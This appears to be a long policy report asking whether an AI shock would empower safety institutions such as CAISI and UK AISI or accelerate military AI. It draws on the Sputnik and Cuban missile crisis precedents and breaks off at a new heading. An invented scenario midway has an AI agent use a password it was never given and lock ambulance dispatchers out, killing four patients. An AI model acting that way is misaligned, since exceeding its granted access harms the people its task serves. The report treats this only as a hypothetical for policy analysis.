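# Whether an AI Shock Would Empower Safety Institutions or Accelerate Military AI

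## How a crisis moves money and authority between government agencies

An AI shock is a sudden, widely noticed event involving artificial intelligence that makes a government reconsider who should control the technology. After frightening events, governments give particular agencies money, legal powers and seats at meetings. After an AI shock, the likely recipients are safety institutions and national security agencies. Safety institutions are public bodies that test, limit or regulate a technology because of its dangers, though only some have legal powers. National security agencies are the defence, intelligence and related bodies that work to protect the state and keep it ahead of its rivals. If these agencies receive most of what a government gives out, the result may be military AI acceleration, meaning faster funding, development or adoption of AI for defence and intelligence use.

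People who worry about AI often expect a shock to help safety institutions. They speak of a "warning shot", a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to act. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who expects that once "some scary thing happens" there may be sudden interest in strengthening the small American office that tests AI models.

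An AI crisis could well empower safety institutions, but it is about as easy to argue that it would accelerate military AI. Most alarming events make people fear both the technology itself, which is a reason to restrain it, and what an enemy will do with it, which is a reason to get more of it sooner. Defence ministries are also better prepared to receive new money and authority. They already have budget lines, contractors, staff with security clearances and friends in the legislature, while the public bodies that test advanced AI models date from 2023. Both sides could also gain, since a state can keep a dangerous tool from the public while speeding up its own use of it.

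### Three kinds of AI shock

One kind of shock is a rival's advance, in which a foreign state or company demonstrates something that others thought was years away. This weakens the others' relative position, even if nobody is hurt. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", referring to the satellite the Soviet Union launched in 1957.

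In an accident or loss of control, the harm is real but nobody intended it. The system fails, or it pursues its task in ways that its operators did not foresee and cannot stop. In deliberate misuse, somebody uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, by breaking into a network, designing a pathogen or running a fraud. The British government drew this distinction in a ministerial statement of 24 February (Parallel Parliament, 2025), warning that risks may come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people who misuse them.

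The type of AI shock affects which agency seems suited to respond. If someone misuses AI, police and intelligence agencies would normally look for the perpetrator. If the shock is an accident, attention turns to the company that built or ran the system, and overseeing companies is normally a regulator's job. If a rival makes an advance, there is no culprit to find, and the government's task is to catch up.

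One event can fit more than one category. If an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) escapes from a test and breaks into a hospital's computers, the engineers who ran the test will see an accident, and the hospital's security staff will see an intrusion. Governments can also describe one kind of crisis in the language of another. British ministers used the language of a superpower race to introduce a safety institution. The foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity", though no rival had launched anything and the surprise came from "a technology of our own creation".

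### The agencies on each side

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. In June 2025 the Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's work changed less than this language suggested. CAISI signs voluntary agreements with AI developers, runs unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security (cyber-attacks, biological and chemical weapons), examines foreign models for hidden backdoors, and helps industry write voluntary standards. According to NIST, CAISI agreed in May 2026 with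 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release.

CAISI cannot order a company to submit a model or block one itself. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or the AI companies is legally required to heed it. Its responsibilities are not in statute, though a House committee voted in June 2026 to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has since renamed it again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI, but CAISI remains the familiar name.

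Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It tests advanced models, studies how they fail and develops ways to make them safer. The UK government's press release on the new name, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, promised a team on criminal misuse and closer work with the defence ministry's science laboratory, and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that the institute's work "won't change", so the renaming alone is weak evidence of a takeover by the security agencies. The limits on the institute's powers have not changed either. According to evidence published by the UK Parliament, it "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". The Ada Lovelace Institute,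 a research group, wants a separate regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. It argues that UK AISI still depends on companies' goodwill, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

The most important security agency here is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the US defence department that intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. If an AI model finds flaws in software, the NSA can help to repair them, or it can keep them secret and exploit them against foreign targets. The US government has a standing procedure for choosing between the two, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The defence department as a whole wants AI for sorting intelligence, planning operations, running supplies and guiding weapons. Both the NSA and the department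 already have a link to the civilian testers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group called TRAINS, formed in November 2024 with the safety institute as chair and the defence department and the NSA as members. Its tests cover "conventional military capabilities" as well as nuclear, chemical and biological risks. By May 2026, more than ten agencies took part.

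### Measuring who gains

Four things are worth counting after a shock: budget, legal authority, staff, and a seat where decisions are made.

Budget means money that a legislature has provided. Ministers announce sums and committees authorise them long before anyone can spend them, and sometimes the money is never spent. Both the proportional and the absolute size of an increase matter, because a sum that would double CAISI's budget would be a tiny fraction of the defence department's.

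Legal authority is the power to compel actions such as handing over a model, delaying a release or paying a fine. An agency can lack this power even when its parent department has it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. Transformer found that CAISI, which is part of the department, had tested at least one of them but had little influence on the decision.

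Staffing includes how many people an agency has, how skilled they are, and who can hire and fire them. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British AI minister, Narayan (2026), used the factory inspectorate of 1833 as an example of why staff matter. Earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so Parliament created an inspectorate, starting with four inspectors. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has less than a third as many staff as UK AISI, by Transformer's count, and in April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days.

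A seat is the hardest of the four to judge, because it counts as a gain only if its holder can say unwelcome things from it. In July 2026, the prime minister moved UK AISI into the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). That looks like a promotion. The American case is less clear. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would go to the White House and answer to its science and cyber directors. Some observers told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that being closer to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings to suit the industry. By then, in November 2026, the centre had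 no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

Together, these measures allow four outcomes: the safety side gains, the security side gains, both gain, or neither does. Neither may gain if a government commissions a study or asks companies to police themselves without changing any agency's money or authority. The "both" category can include very unequal gains, such as a few new inspectors alongside a vast new weapons programme.

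The outcome depends on what an agency does with new money or authority, and its status as civilian or military doesn't reliably show whether it will favour restraint or speed. CAISI is civilian, but its official tasks include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and ensuring American dominance of international standards. UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office together with responsibility for spreading AI through the public sector. On the military side, a defence department directive requires human judgment over the use of force by autonomous weapons, and the NSA spends part of its effort on closing security holes.

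### Theories that predict who gains

Political scientists have studied versions of this question since the 1970s, mostly using American cases. Each of their theories explains a different stage of the response to a crisis, so the theories conflict less than they seem to.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) covers the first weeks after a focusing event, a sudden, harmful and visible event that pushes a problem up the political agenda. Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that the response depended largely on whether an organised community of experts was ready to explain the event and press for a remedy, and not on harm alone. Earthquakes had such a community, the seismologists and engineers who wanted safer buildings. Hurricanes mostly lacked one, and Congress talked about relief for the victims. Applied to AI, the theory suggests an advantage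 for whichever side has people ready to say on the first day what went wrong. The theory fits accidents and misuse better than a rival's advance, which has no victims.

Critics often call the idea of a focusing event circular, because people apply the label only after an event has changed something. Birkland avoided this by defining *potential* focusing events by features visible at the time, such as suddenness and concentrated harm, and then measuring separately whether the agenda changed. This removes the circularity but does not establish the direction of the change.

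John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) helps explain which direction policy takes after a crisis. Kingdon described three streams in government: problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have drafted, and politics, which includes elections and the public mood. Change can pass during a policy window, a short period when a problem, a ready-made proposal and political will coincide. Advocates spend years refining a proposal and then attach it to whatever problem arises, so the way to forecast the response to a shock is to look at which proposals already existed. In Washington, the safety side's proposals include the Great American AI Act, a draft bill described by Transformer. It would move CAISI out of NIST and have it license the private auditors who check AI companies. Companies would need an auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's advice.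 If this is the strongest draft available when a window opens, a shock may well produce audits without enforcement.

Critics reply that the streams are not separate, because the same officials define problems and write proposals. They also object that a theory with so many components can fit any result afterwards. Kingdon conceded in a later edition that the streams also touch at other times. The prediction about the shelf can still be tested, because anyone can list the available drafts before a shock and check the list after it.

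Agencies then start to compete. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971) argued that a government's choice is often the result of bargaining among officials whose views reflect the posts they hold. Morton Halperin's *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974) added that agencies fight hardest for what they see as their essential mission and may turn down work outside it. CAISI is part of NIST, whose mission is measurement. NIST does this work with industry's cooperation, and a power to punish companies would endanger that cooperation. Its parent, the Department of Commerce, exists to promote economic growth. NIST and Commerce may therefore not want the authority that a shock would offer them, which is one reason some lawmakers have talked of moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, State or War (the administration's name for the defence department).

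Amy Zegart's *Flawed by Design* (1999) explains why the security side can also move faster. Organised interests fight in Congress over the design of regulatory agencies, and the losers build weaknesses into them. Few outside groups lobby over the design of intelligence agencies, so presidents and the agencies themselves largely decide it. On this account, a president can enlarge the NSA's role by order within a week, while CAISI has to wait for a statute. The argument applies poorly to Britain, where the prime minister rearranged half a dozen departments in a single announcement.

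Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that this bargaining matters less than it seems, because the president picks the people who bargain and can overrule them. An answer in Halperin's account is that presidents depend on agencies for facts and options, and cannot supervise how agencies carry out an order. Transformer's reporting on June 2026 still gives Krasner some support. It describes a contest among people with personal access to the president, several of them from outside the agencies concerned. In an administration like that, such access may predict outcomes better than an organisation chart does.

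Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A leader declares that something threatens the survival of the state, and if an audience such as the legislature or the public accepts the claim, measures that would normally be out of bounds become acceptable. If the audience does not accept it, the leader has only attempted securitisation. Securitising a technology tends to take decisions about it away from civilian agencies. Leicht, in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, counts AI as more securitised whenever decisions about it get "moved from civilian and commercial circles to the national security space".

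In a March 2025 essay, Leicht mainly argues that this shift is not inevitable. Private investors were paying for AI development, so the state had no need to. Military contracts were tiny, and the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted government kept out. Leicht also argues that many of those who predicted securitisation stood to gain from it. Leading developers could use government ties to shut out newcomers, defence start-ups could win contracts, and safety advocates could get a hearing from Republicans reluctant to regulate business. But Leicht grants that the security interest "could easily outweigh" these barriers, above all after an external shock, so the barriers are best read as describing calm periods.

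Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) traces the ratchet effect through the wars and depressions of American history. The ratchet effect is the tendency of government powers gained in a crisis to shrink afterwards, but not to their earlier level. The powers expand quickly, and officials and beneficiaries grow used to them. The effect should favour whichever agencies gain power in the first months, and secrecy probably strengthens it, because outsiders cannot easily show that a classified programme has outlived its purpose. Randall Holcombe tested the idea on federal spending in 1993 and found steady growth rather than the sudden, lasting increases the theory implies. Higgs had argued, however, that spending is a poor measure and that the lasting changes are in statutes, court precedents and habits of mind. Legal authority is therefore the measure to track longest after an AI shock.

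### An invented incident

Suppose a software company runs an AI agent to maintain a regional ambulance service's computers. One night the agent locks the dispatchers out for nine hours, and four patients die waiting for ambulances. The agent got in with a password that nobody had given it, and that a foreign intelligence service had stolen a year earlier.

By morning this is a focusing event by any definition. If officials call it a malfunction, the relevant experts are engineers who study why agents exceed their instructions, and the evidence is in the company's logs. CAISI can ask for those logs and test the model, but it cannot compel the company to do anything. That is an obvious gap in its authority, and Congress already has a half-written bill to fill it. Zegart's account suggests that the company and its competitors will lobby to weaken the bill. A weaker version may pass some months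 later.

If officials call it an attack, the main question becomes who used the stolen password. The NSA may be able to answer that from communications it has intercepted. CAISI's evaluations are unclassified, and its staff may be absent from the meeting even if they can explain what the agent did. The president tells the country that a foreign power has killed Americans, Congress agrees, and the NSA receives money and the right to examine new models before their public release, all without Congress having to pass a bill for auditors.

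The crisis can also be described in terms of what the agent could do as a weapon, without asking who was to blame. A defence official points out that an agent able to shut down an emergency service by accident could do the same to an enemy on purpose, and that rivals will have noticed. The deaths then become an argument for building more such agents, and the defence department takes the lead.

Suppose an inquiry two years later finds no foreign involvement and concludes that the agent came across the password in an old file. By then the NSA has hired its analysts, and companies have built its examination into their release schedules. Officials can quickly correct the description of the event, but the NSA would lose the work only if somebody in government wanted to take it back.

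## Sputnik, 1957: a military research agency and a civilian space agency

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. It carried no weapon and harmed nobody, but a rocket that could lift a satellite could probably also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, so the satellite's weight mattered. In NASA's *Sputnik Night*, an American military official at a space congress in Barcelona remarks that 18 pounds would put the Russians ahead, but "if it weighs 180 pounds, I'm scared!" Sputnik weighed 184 pounds. In November a second Soviet satellite, weighing half a ton, carried a dog into orbit. On 6 December the American rocket meant to launch a satellite in response blew up on its launch pad in front of television cameras.

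Sputnik was the clearest case of a shock caused by a rival's advance. Within a year, the United States had created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) inside the Defense Department and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) outside it. The usual lesson of Sputnik, that a frightened government can hand a dangerous technology to civilians, is only half right. People draw it because NASA is the agency most of them remember.

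### The services bid for space

Before Sputnik, the armed services had taken little interest in space. Day's *Invitation to Struggle* describes small groups of enthusiasts in the Army and the Air Force whose superiors funded little beyond studies. When the Air Force approved a reconnaissance satellite in 1956, it allocated $3 million, less than a tenth of what full development needed. The defence secretary's office told General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's long-range missile programme, to stop mentioning space in speeches.

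After the launch, all the services wanted a role in space. Within a week the Air Force had combined three thinly funded studies into one manned space plane, Dyna-Soar, and by January its wish list included nuclear rockets to supply bases on the Moon. The Army proposed a spy satellite with a television camera. Wernher von Braun's team of German rocket engineers, who worked for the Army in Huntsville, Alabama, won permission to launch a scientific satellite and had it in orbit by the end of January. The Navy already ran the only satellite project with enough money and was willing to take on more. Officers had drafted much of this before the launch and now had a reason to propose it, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict.

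President Dwight Eisenhower, a retired general, distrusted the rush to respond to Sputnik. He played the satellite down in public, partly to limit spending, and he suspected that the military services cared more about claiming bureaucratic territory than about their missions. He first tried to take space programs away from the services while keeping them in the Defense Department. Neil McElroy, the new defence secretary, proposed an agency in his office that would control the money and assign the work. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected in December, without success.

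ARPA was created on 7 February 1958 with control of all military space programmes. It also had temporary authority over civilian space programmes until Congress decided otherwise, for at most a year. The agency is now called DARPA, and DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* describes its purpose ever since as maintaining American technological superiority.

Over the same two days, Eisenhower also secretly put the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), supported by ARPA, in charge of a satellite that would photograph the Soviet Union and drop the film back to earth. The project became CORONA. The Air Force had therefore lost much of its space programme to other parts of the national security establishment before any civilian space agency existed.

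### Why Eisenhower chose a civilian agency

On 4 February 1958 Eisenhower still thought the Pentagon could house the whole space programme. He cared most about military projects and saw no sense in paying to duplicate everything. He was also not eager to reach the Moon. According to NASA's account, he told Republican leaders that day that "we didn't have any enemies on the moon!" On 5 March he approved a separate civilian agency.

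*The Budget Bureau's Administrative Doctrine and the Creation of an Independent NASA* (Finan, 2023) places his change of mind earlier, in November or December. That is hard to reconcile with the record of the February meeting, which is better evidence than participants' later recollections.

Some of the pressure for a civilian agency came from James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom Eisenhower had appointed on 7 November as the first presidential science adviser. Killian warned him at the end of December that many scientists had "deeply felt convictions" against military control. They expected it to confine research to military goals and to make every American satellite look like part of a weapon. If the best scientists stayed away, the country would fall further behind. Vice-President Richard Nixon argued that a programme entirely separate from the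 military would do most for America's position in the world.

Before NASA existed, the civilian space programme also had a national security use that officials did not advertise. Nobody had settled whether a satellite could lawfully pass over another country. In 1955 Eisenhower's advisers recommended launching a small scientific satellite first to establish "freedom of space", so that spy satellites could later fly over Soviet territory under the same rule. That is partly why the government chose the Navy's Vanguard rocket, which had no direct connection to a weapon, over the Army's. According to Day, the CIA put $2.5 million into Vanguard.

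Shanahan (2014), in *Eisenhower's Parallel Track*, goes further and argues that Sputnik had no effect on policies already in place. This is persuasive about the direction of policy, since Eisenhower had wanted scientific and military work in space kept separate from 1955, but much less so about institutions. In September 1957 there was no ARPA, no NASA and no presidential science adviser, and Day finds little sign that space was about to become a major enterprise. Sputnik seems to have determined the timing and scale of what followed.

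### What the Budget Bureau and Congress changed

Eisenhower gave the drafting to the Bureau of the Budget, which prepared the federal budget and also designed government agencies. Its planners considered leaving space with the Pentagon, giving it to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), or creating a department of science. They chose to build on the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), a civilian body of about 8,000 people that had researched flight since 1915.

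The Bureau would not keep NACA's governing structure, though. A committee of scientists and engineers ran NACA and picked its director, and most of the scientists advising the White House favoured this arrangement. William Finan, the Bureau official in charge, insisted on a single administrator who would answer to the president. (The historian Finan is his son, so his account may give the Bureau too much credit.) The Bureau thought a committee would move too slowly, and NACA's leaders had never run such a political programme. Eisenhower agreed, saying on 5 March that such committees "have failed badly to give necessary control".

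The drafters excluded the Defense Department. When the bill was ready in late March, ten agencies had five or six days to comment on it, and Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, supposedly said that it had "whizzed through the Pentagon on a motorcycle". Donald Quarles, McElroy's deputy, asked for NASA to have the same relationship with his department as NACA had, helping with whatever projects the department chose to give it. Finan recounts that the Bureau refused.

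Eisenhower sent the bill to Congress on 2 April, with a message calling for a civilian agency. The House insisted on a committee to link NASA with the military. The Senate wanted a strong policy board above the administrator, which Eisenhower saw as an intrusion on presidential authority until Johnson suggested in July that the president chair the board. The Bureau's draft also allowed NASA, for three years, to take over any other agency's civilian space work and simply report the transfer to Congress. Congress kept this power but gave itself a veto over transfers from January 1959.

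None of this crippled NASA. Zegart's argument that the losing side in Congress builds weaknesses into regulators barely applies here, probably because NASA regulated nobody. Aerospace companies could expect contracts from it and had no reason to want it weak.

### What the military kept

Eisenhower signed the Space Act on 29 July 1958. The act let the Defense Department keep all activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons, military operations or national defence, and the president would settle doubtful cases. The department therefore kept military satellites and the missiles, where most of the money was.

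NASA opened on 1 October 1958 and grew mainly by taking over Army organisations. It acquired the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California that December and had von Braun's rocket organisation by July 1960, which ended the Army's space programme. The Air Force lost human spaceflight to NASA but gained responsibility for large rockets in September 1959, when McElroy took military space away from ARPA and returned it to the services. ARPA was then nineteen months old, and it survived as a sponsor of advanced research. Of the two agencies created in response to Sputnik, the military one was the first to lose its original mission, and the Air Force, an older military organisation, benefited.

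The committee that Congress had created to link the two sides soon failed. In 1959 the Air Force developed an upper stage for its rockets without telling NASA, which was paying for a similar one. NASA cancelled its own when it found out, and Day puts the cost of the duplication at $16 million. NASA was legally independent, but it launched spacecraft on Air Force missiles and used Air Force ground stations. In its early years it could not have flown much without the military's help.

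The secret CORONA satellite program returned its first film from orbit in August 1960. The next year, the CIA and the Air Force brought their spy satellites under a joint body, the National Reconnaissance Office, whose existence the government did not admit until 1992. For three decades, the United States had a secret space agency that photographed other countries, and having a civilian agency that broadcast its launches made the secret one easier to defend.

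### Whether the science advisers restrained anything

NASA was never a safety institution by this report's definition. It could not inspect a missile or delay a military launch, and its job was to catch up with the Soviet Union. The better evidence for restraint concerns nuclear weapons, because Sputnik changed who could talk to the president about testing them.

Earlier in 1957, most of the technical advice reaching Eisenhower opposed a nuclear test ban. That June he discussed a ban with Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, which built the bombs, and with the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, all of whom were against it. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007), which dates the meeting two years too early, reports that Teller told Eisenhower that halting tests would be "a crime against humanity". The Federation of American Scientists' *Test Ban* (1957), a newsletter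 item published three days before Sputnik, reported that the chances of a ban had disappeared for the moment.

A Science Advisory Committee had existed since 1951 in an office that planned wartime mobilisation, but President Truman had never asked it for anything. On 15 October Eisenhower called in its members to ask whether the Soviet Union was moving ahead of the United States in science. They wanted the president to have an adviser supported by a committee. Within weeks Killian became the adviser, and the group moved into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

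Its chairman at the time, the physicist Isidor Rabi, returned on 29 October with a proposal about testing. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957) records that Rabi's group believed the warhead on the coming Soviet missile would share a flaw with early American warheads: a nuclear explosion high in the air nearby would set it off too soon and too weakly. The group used this evidence to argue for both a new weapon and restraint. It said the United States should build a missile defence to exploit the flaw, and should consider stopping tests at once, before Soviet engineers discovered it. Strauss questioned the assumptions. Rabi told Eisenhower that accepting the views of Teller and Lawrence had been a great mistake, but then clarified that the group recommended the missile defence outright and wanted a halt to tests only studied.

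The study followed in January 1958. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, told the National Security Council that nuclear testing was making the United States lose the propaganda contest, and Killian offered to have the question examined. The physicist Hans Bethe led the working group, which consisted mostly of military officers and government weapons and intelligence specialists. Jacobson and Stein (1966) wrote in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* that the group more or less unanimously favoured a halt in the near future, but they had not seen its report. The State Department's text of the *Report of the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group* is more equivocal. The group concluded that some 70 monitoring stations in the Soviet Union and China, together with inspectors who could go wherever they suspected a test, would detect everything except some small underground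 explosions. It could not agree on whether a halt would help or hurt the United States militarily.

The advisory committee itself turned these findings into advice when it met in Puerto Rico on 8–10 April. It concluded that only a halt would preserve the American lead for at least several years, and it wanted an agreement as soon as possible after that summer's tests. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) recorded the conclusion in a secret list of its main actions, and Killian passed the report to the cabinet members preparing for a summit.

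On 31 March 1958, having just finished a large series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing, which pressed the United States to decide whether to do the same. Dulles had expected this and had already argued within the administration for stopping first. On 28 April Eisenhower wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing that experts from both sides study how to police a halt. The State Department drafted the letter and, according to Jacobson and Stein, did not consult the Defense Department or the AEC. Khrushchev surprised most of Washington by accepting. James Fisk, a member of the advisory committee, led the American experts at Geneva that summer. The two sides agreed that a control system was feasible, and on 22 August Eisenhower offered to suspend testing for a year from 31 October. The United States set off 77 nuclear explosions in 1958 before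 it stopped, more than in any earlier year.

Eisenhower's science advisers probably did not cause the moratorium, but without them it is hard to picture him overruling Defense and the AEC on a technical matter. Dulles already wanted a halt for diplomatic reasons, and people would have feared radioactive fallout even if Sputnik had never flown. But Killian's committee could argue with Strauss and Teller about warhead design and seismology, which Dulles could not do. It could also reach the president without going through the departments. In *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*, a note on the Geneva talks, Killian mentions that he has not coordinated his views with State, Defense or the AEC. In 1959 Eisenhower extended the suspension by two months over the objections of Defense and the AEC, as Time magazine reported.

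However, they argued for a halt on the grounds that it would keep the United States ahead, and much of their work was military. Of the first two dozen entries in the President's Science Advisory Committee's list, seven concern arms limits or detecting tests, and fourteen concern missiles, submarine hunting, chemical and biological weapons and other military subjects. The committee also helped start Argus, a set of high-altitude nuclear explosions that ARPA directed in August and September 1958. One of its panels called for a study of whether anyone could monitor a ban on testing long-range rockets, the technology that had caused the alarm, but no such ban followed.

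The moratorium lasted nearly three years and seems to have restrained the United States. Jacobson and Stein found that the American weapons laboratories made few preparations to resume testing and lost some of their skill and morale. Bethe thought that the Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout. In the late summer of 1961 the Soviet Union broke the moratorium and carried out about fifty tests in three months. A treaty banning tests everywhere except underground came only in 1963.

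### Who gained

The military received far more money than the civilian space agency. ARPA's first budget was about $520 million by the usual account, while NASA started with about $340 million, some of it from existing defence projects. Missile programmes dwarfed both, and Eisenhower told Congress in January 1959 that the country was putting close to $7 billion into them that year, roughly twenty times NASA's opening budget. He did limit the growth of total defence spending, which rose only from about $45 billion in fiscal year 1957 to $49 billion in 1959.

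NASA got its largest budgets only after a second shock. The Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth in April 1961, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing on the Moon. NASA's spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1961 to $5.9 billion in 1966, when it reached its highest share of the federal budget, 4.4 per cent. Defence spending was about 43 per cent of the budget that year.

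The National Defense Education Act of September 1958 also authorised roughly $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. Supporters of federal aid to education had been losing in Congress for years. The word "defense" in the Act's title helped them win, which shows that civilian causes can also benefit from the language of security.

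No one gained legal authority to restrain anything. NASA gained the power to run a space programme, but the testing halt depended on the president's word, and no agency could enforce it. NASA also added fewer new staff than it seemed to, since 8,000 of its first 8,240 employees had worked for NACA the day before. More people joined later, but most of them came from the Army.

The side of restraint gained most from the science advisers' access to the president. Killian reported directly to Eisenhower and attended the National Security Council, and his colleagues told the president to his face that he had listened to the wrong people. But the advisers' influence depended on the president's willingness to listen. Richard Nixon, who had argued for a civilian space programme as vice-president, disbanded the advisers' committee in 1973, according to the American Institute of Physics' *United States.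 President's Science Advisory Committee*.

Sputnik therefore belongs in the "both" column, though the shares were very unequal. It is a guide only to an AI shock caused by a rival's advance, which leaves a regulator with no obvious work. The pressure for restraint in 1958 came largely from the fallout from the government's own nuclear tests, and an AI accident would resemble that harm more than a satellite launch.

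Another difference is that the government owned the bombs and paid for the laboratories, so Eisenhower could order nuclear testing to stop. Private companies build the most advanced AI models, so a president who wanted them to stop would need either their consent or legal power over them.

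## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962: a test ban alongside an arms build-up

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case of a shock involving a rival that led to arms control, whereas after Sputnik most of the new money went to the military. Within a year of the crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up an emergency link between their capitals and banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. But both countries kept testing underground, and both had far more long-range missiles at the end of the decade than at the start.

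In October 1962, American spy planes photographed launch sites in Cuba for Soviet nuclear missiles that could reach much of the United States. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The two countries had come close to nuclear war, and Goodby's *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* gives luck much of the credit for avoiding it.

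### The hotline

During the crisis, formal messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and Khrushchev had his final concession read out on Moscow radio to save time. On 20 June 1963, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva signed an agreement to set up a hotline between the capitals. The hotline carried text, not voice, over a transatlantic cable and a radio circuit. *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a short history of the link, traces the idea to efforts before the crisis to keep a war from starting through accident, miscalculation or surprise attack.

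In *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, Kennedy called the hotline "a limited but practical step forward in arms control". It was also the easy part of arms control, since neither government had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector.

### A treaty drafted before the crisis

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, the only nuclear powers in 1958, had been negotiating a total ban on tests since their moratorium began that year. The talks had stalled over small underground explosions, which instruments could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, but Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

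A treaty that left out underground tests would avoid the problem. John McCone, Strauss's successor at the AEC, was one of the first officials to press for one. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), he urged it on Dulles in January 1959, and Dulles replied that it was politically impossible. Eisenhower proposed something close to it that April, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered an atmospheric ban in September 1961. The Soviet Union refused both times. Some supporters of the limited ban wanted to keep testing, which helps explain why it could eventually pass.

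The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) turned the idea into a treaty text. Congress had created ACDA in September 1961 at Kennedy's request, with a director whose job was to advise the president. It was much smaller than the departments it argued with, but it took over most of the State Department's test ban specialists and recruited its own scientists. Goodby, who worked on the negotiations at ACDA, recalls that the agency drafted two treaties in the summer of 1962, one for a total test ban and one for a limited ban. Senior officials from the other departments spent their time on the inspection rules in the first and let the second through with little discussion. American and British diplomats presented both drafts in Geneva on 27 August, seven weeks before the missile crisis began, and the Soviet Union immediately rejected them.

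### How the talks revived

Kennedy and Khrushchev both raised arms control in the messages that ended the crisis. Kennedy wrote that "as we step back from danger" they might make real progress, according to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year because he believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had privately said this would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, and no interpreter had been present. Kennedy was willing to go down to six or even five, but talks in New York collapsed in January 1963, and Khrushchev felt that the Americans had rejected a generous offer. Three months after the crisis, a test ban looked less likely than it had for more than a year.

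Macmillan did most to revive the test-ban talks. On 16 March he wrote to Kennedy suggesting that they send special envoys to Moscow. The State Department was reluctant. Llewellyn Thompson, its chief adviser on Soviet affairs, thought Khrushchev was too busy quarrelling with China, and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, preferred a declaration against giving nuclear weapons to more countries. Kennedy's first reply followed their advice. ACDA then sent the White House an alternative letter, and Kennedy drew on it when he and Macmillan settled the wording of their proposal by telephone. They sent it to Khrushchev on 15 April, and he accepted in May, with complaints.

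On 10 June Kennedy gave a conciliatory speech at American University in Washington and promised not to be the first to resume atmospheric tests. On 2 July Khrushchev finally accepted a ban that left out underground explosions. The envoys met on 15 July and finished the treaty in ten days, working from the text that ACDA had drafted the summer before.

Goodby thinks that without ACDA the key decisions would probably have come only in a second Kennedy term. Goodby wrote the agency's April letter, so this judgment deserves some caution. Burr and Montford give more weight to the leaders' private correspondence and the June speech. But it is hard to dispute the narrower claim that a finished text was ready when Khrushchev changed course.

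The agency gained influence and prestige from this, but no power to stop anyone from testing. It went on to work on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Other departments set up their own arms control offices, partly to compete with it, and Goodby believes that opponents of its mission captured it at times. In 1999 the government merged it into the State Department.

### What the Joint Chiefs obtained

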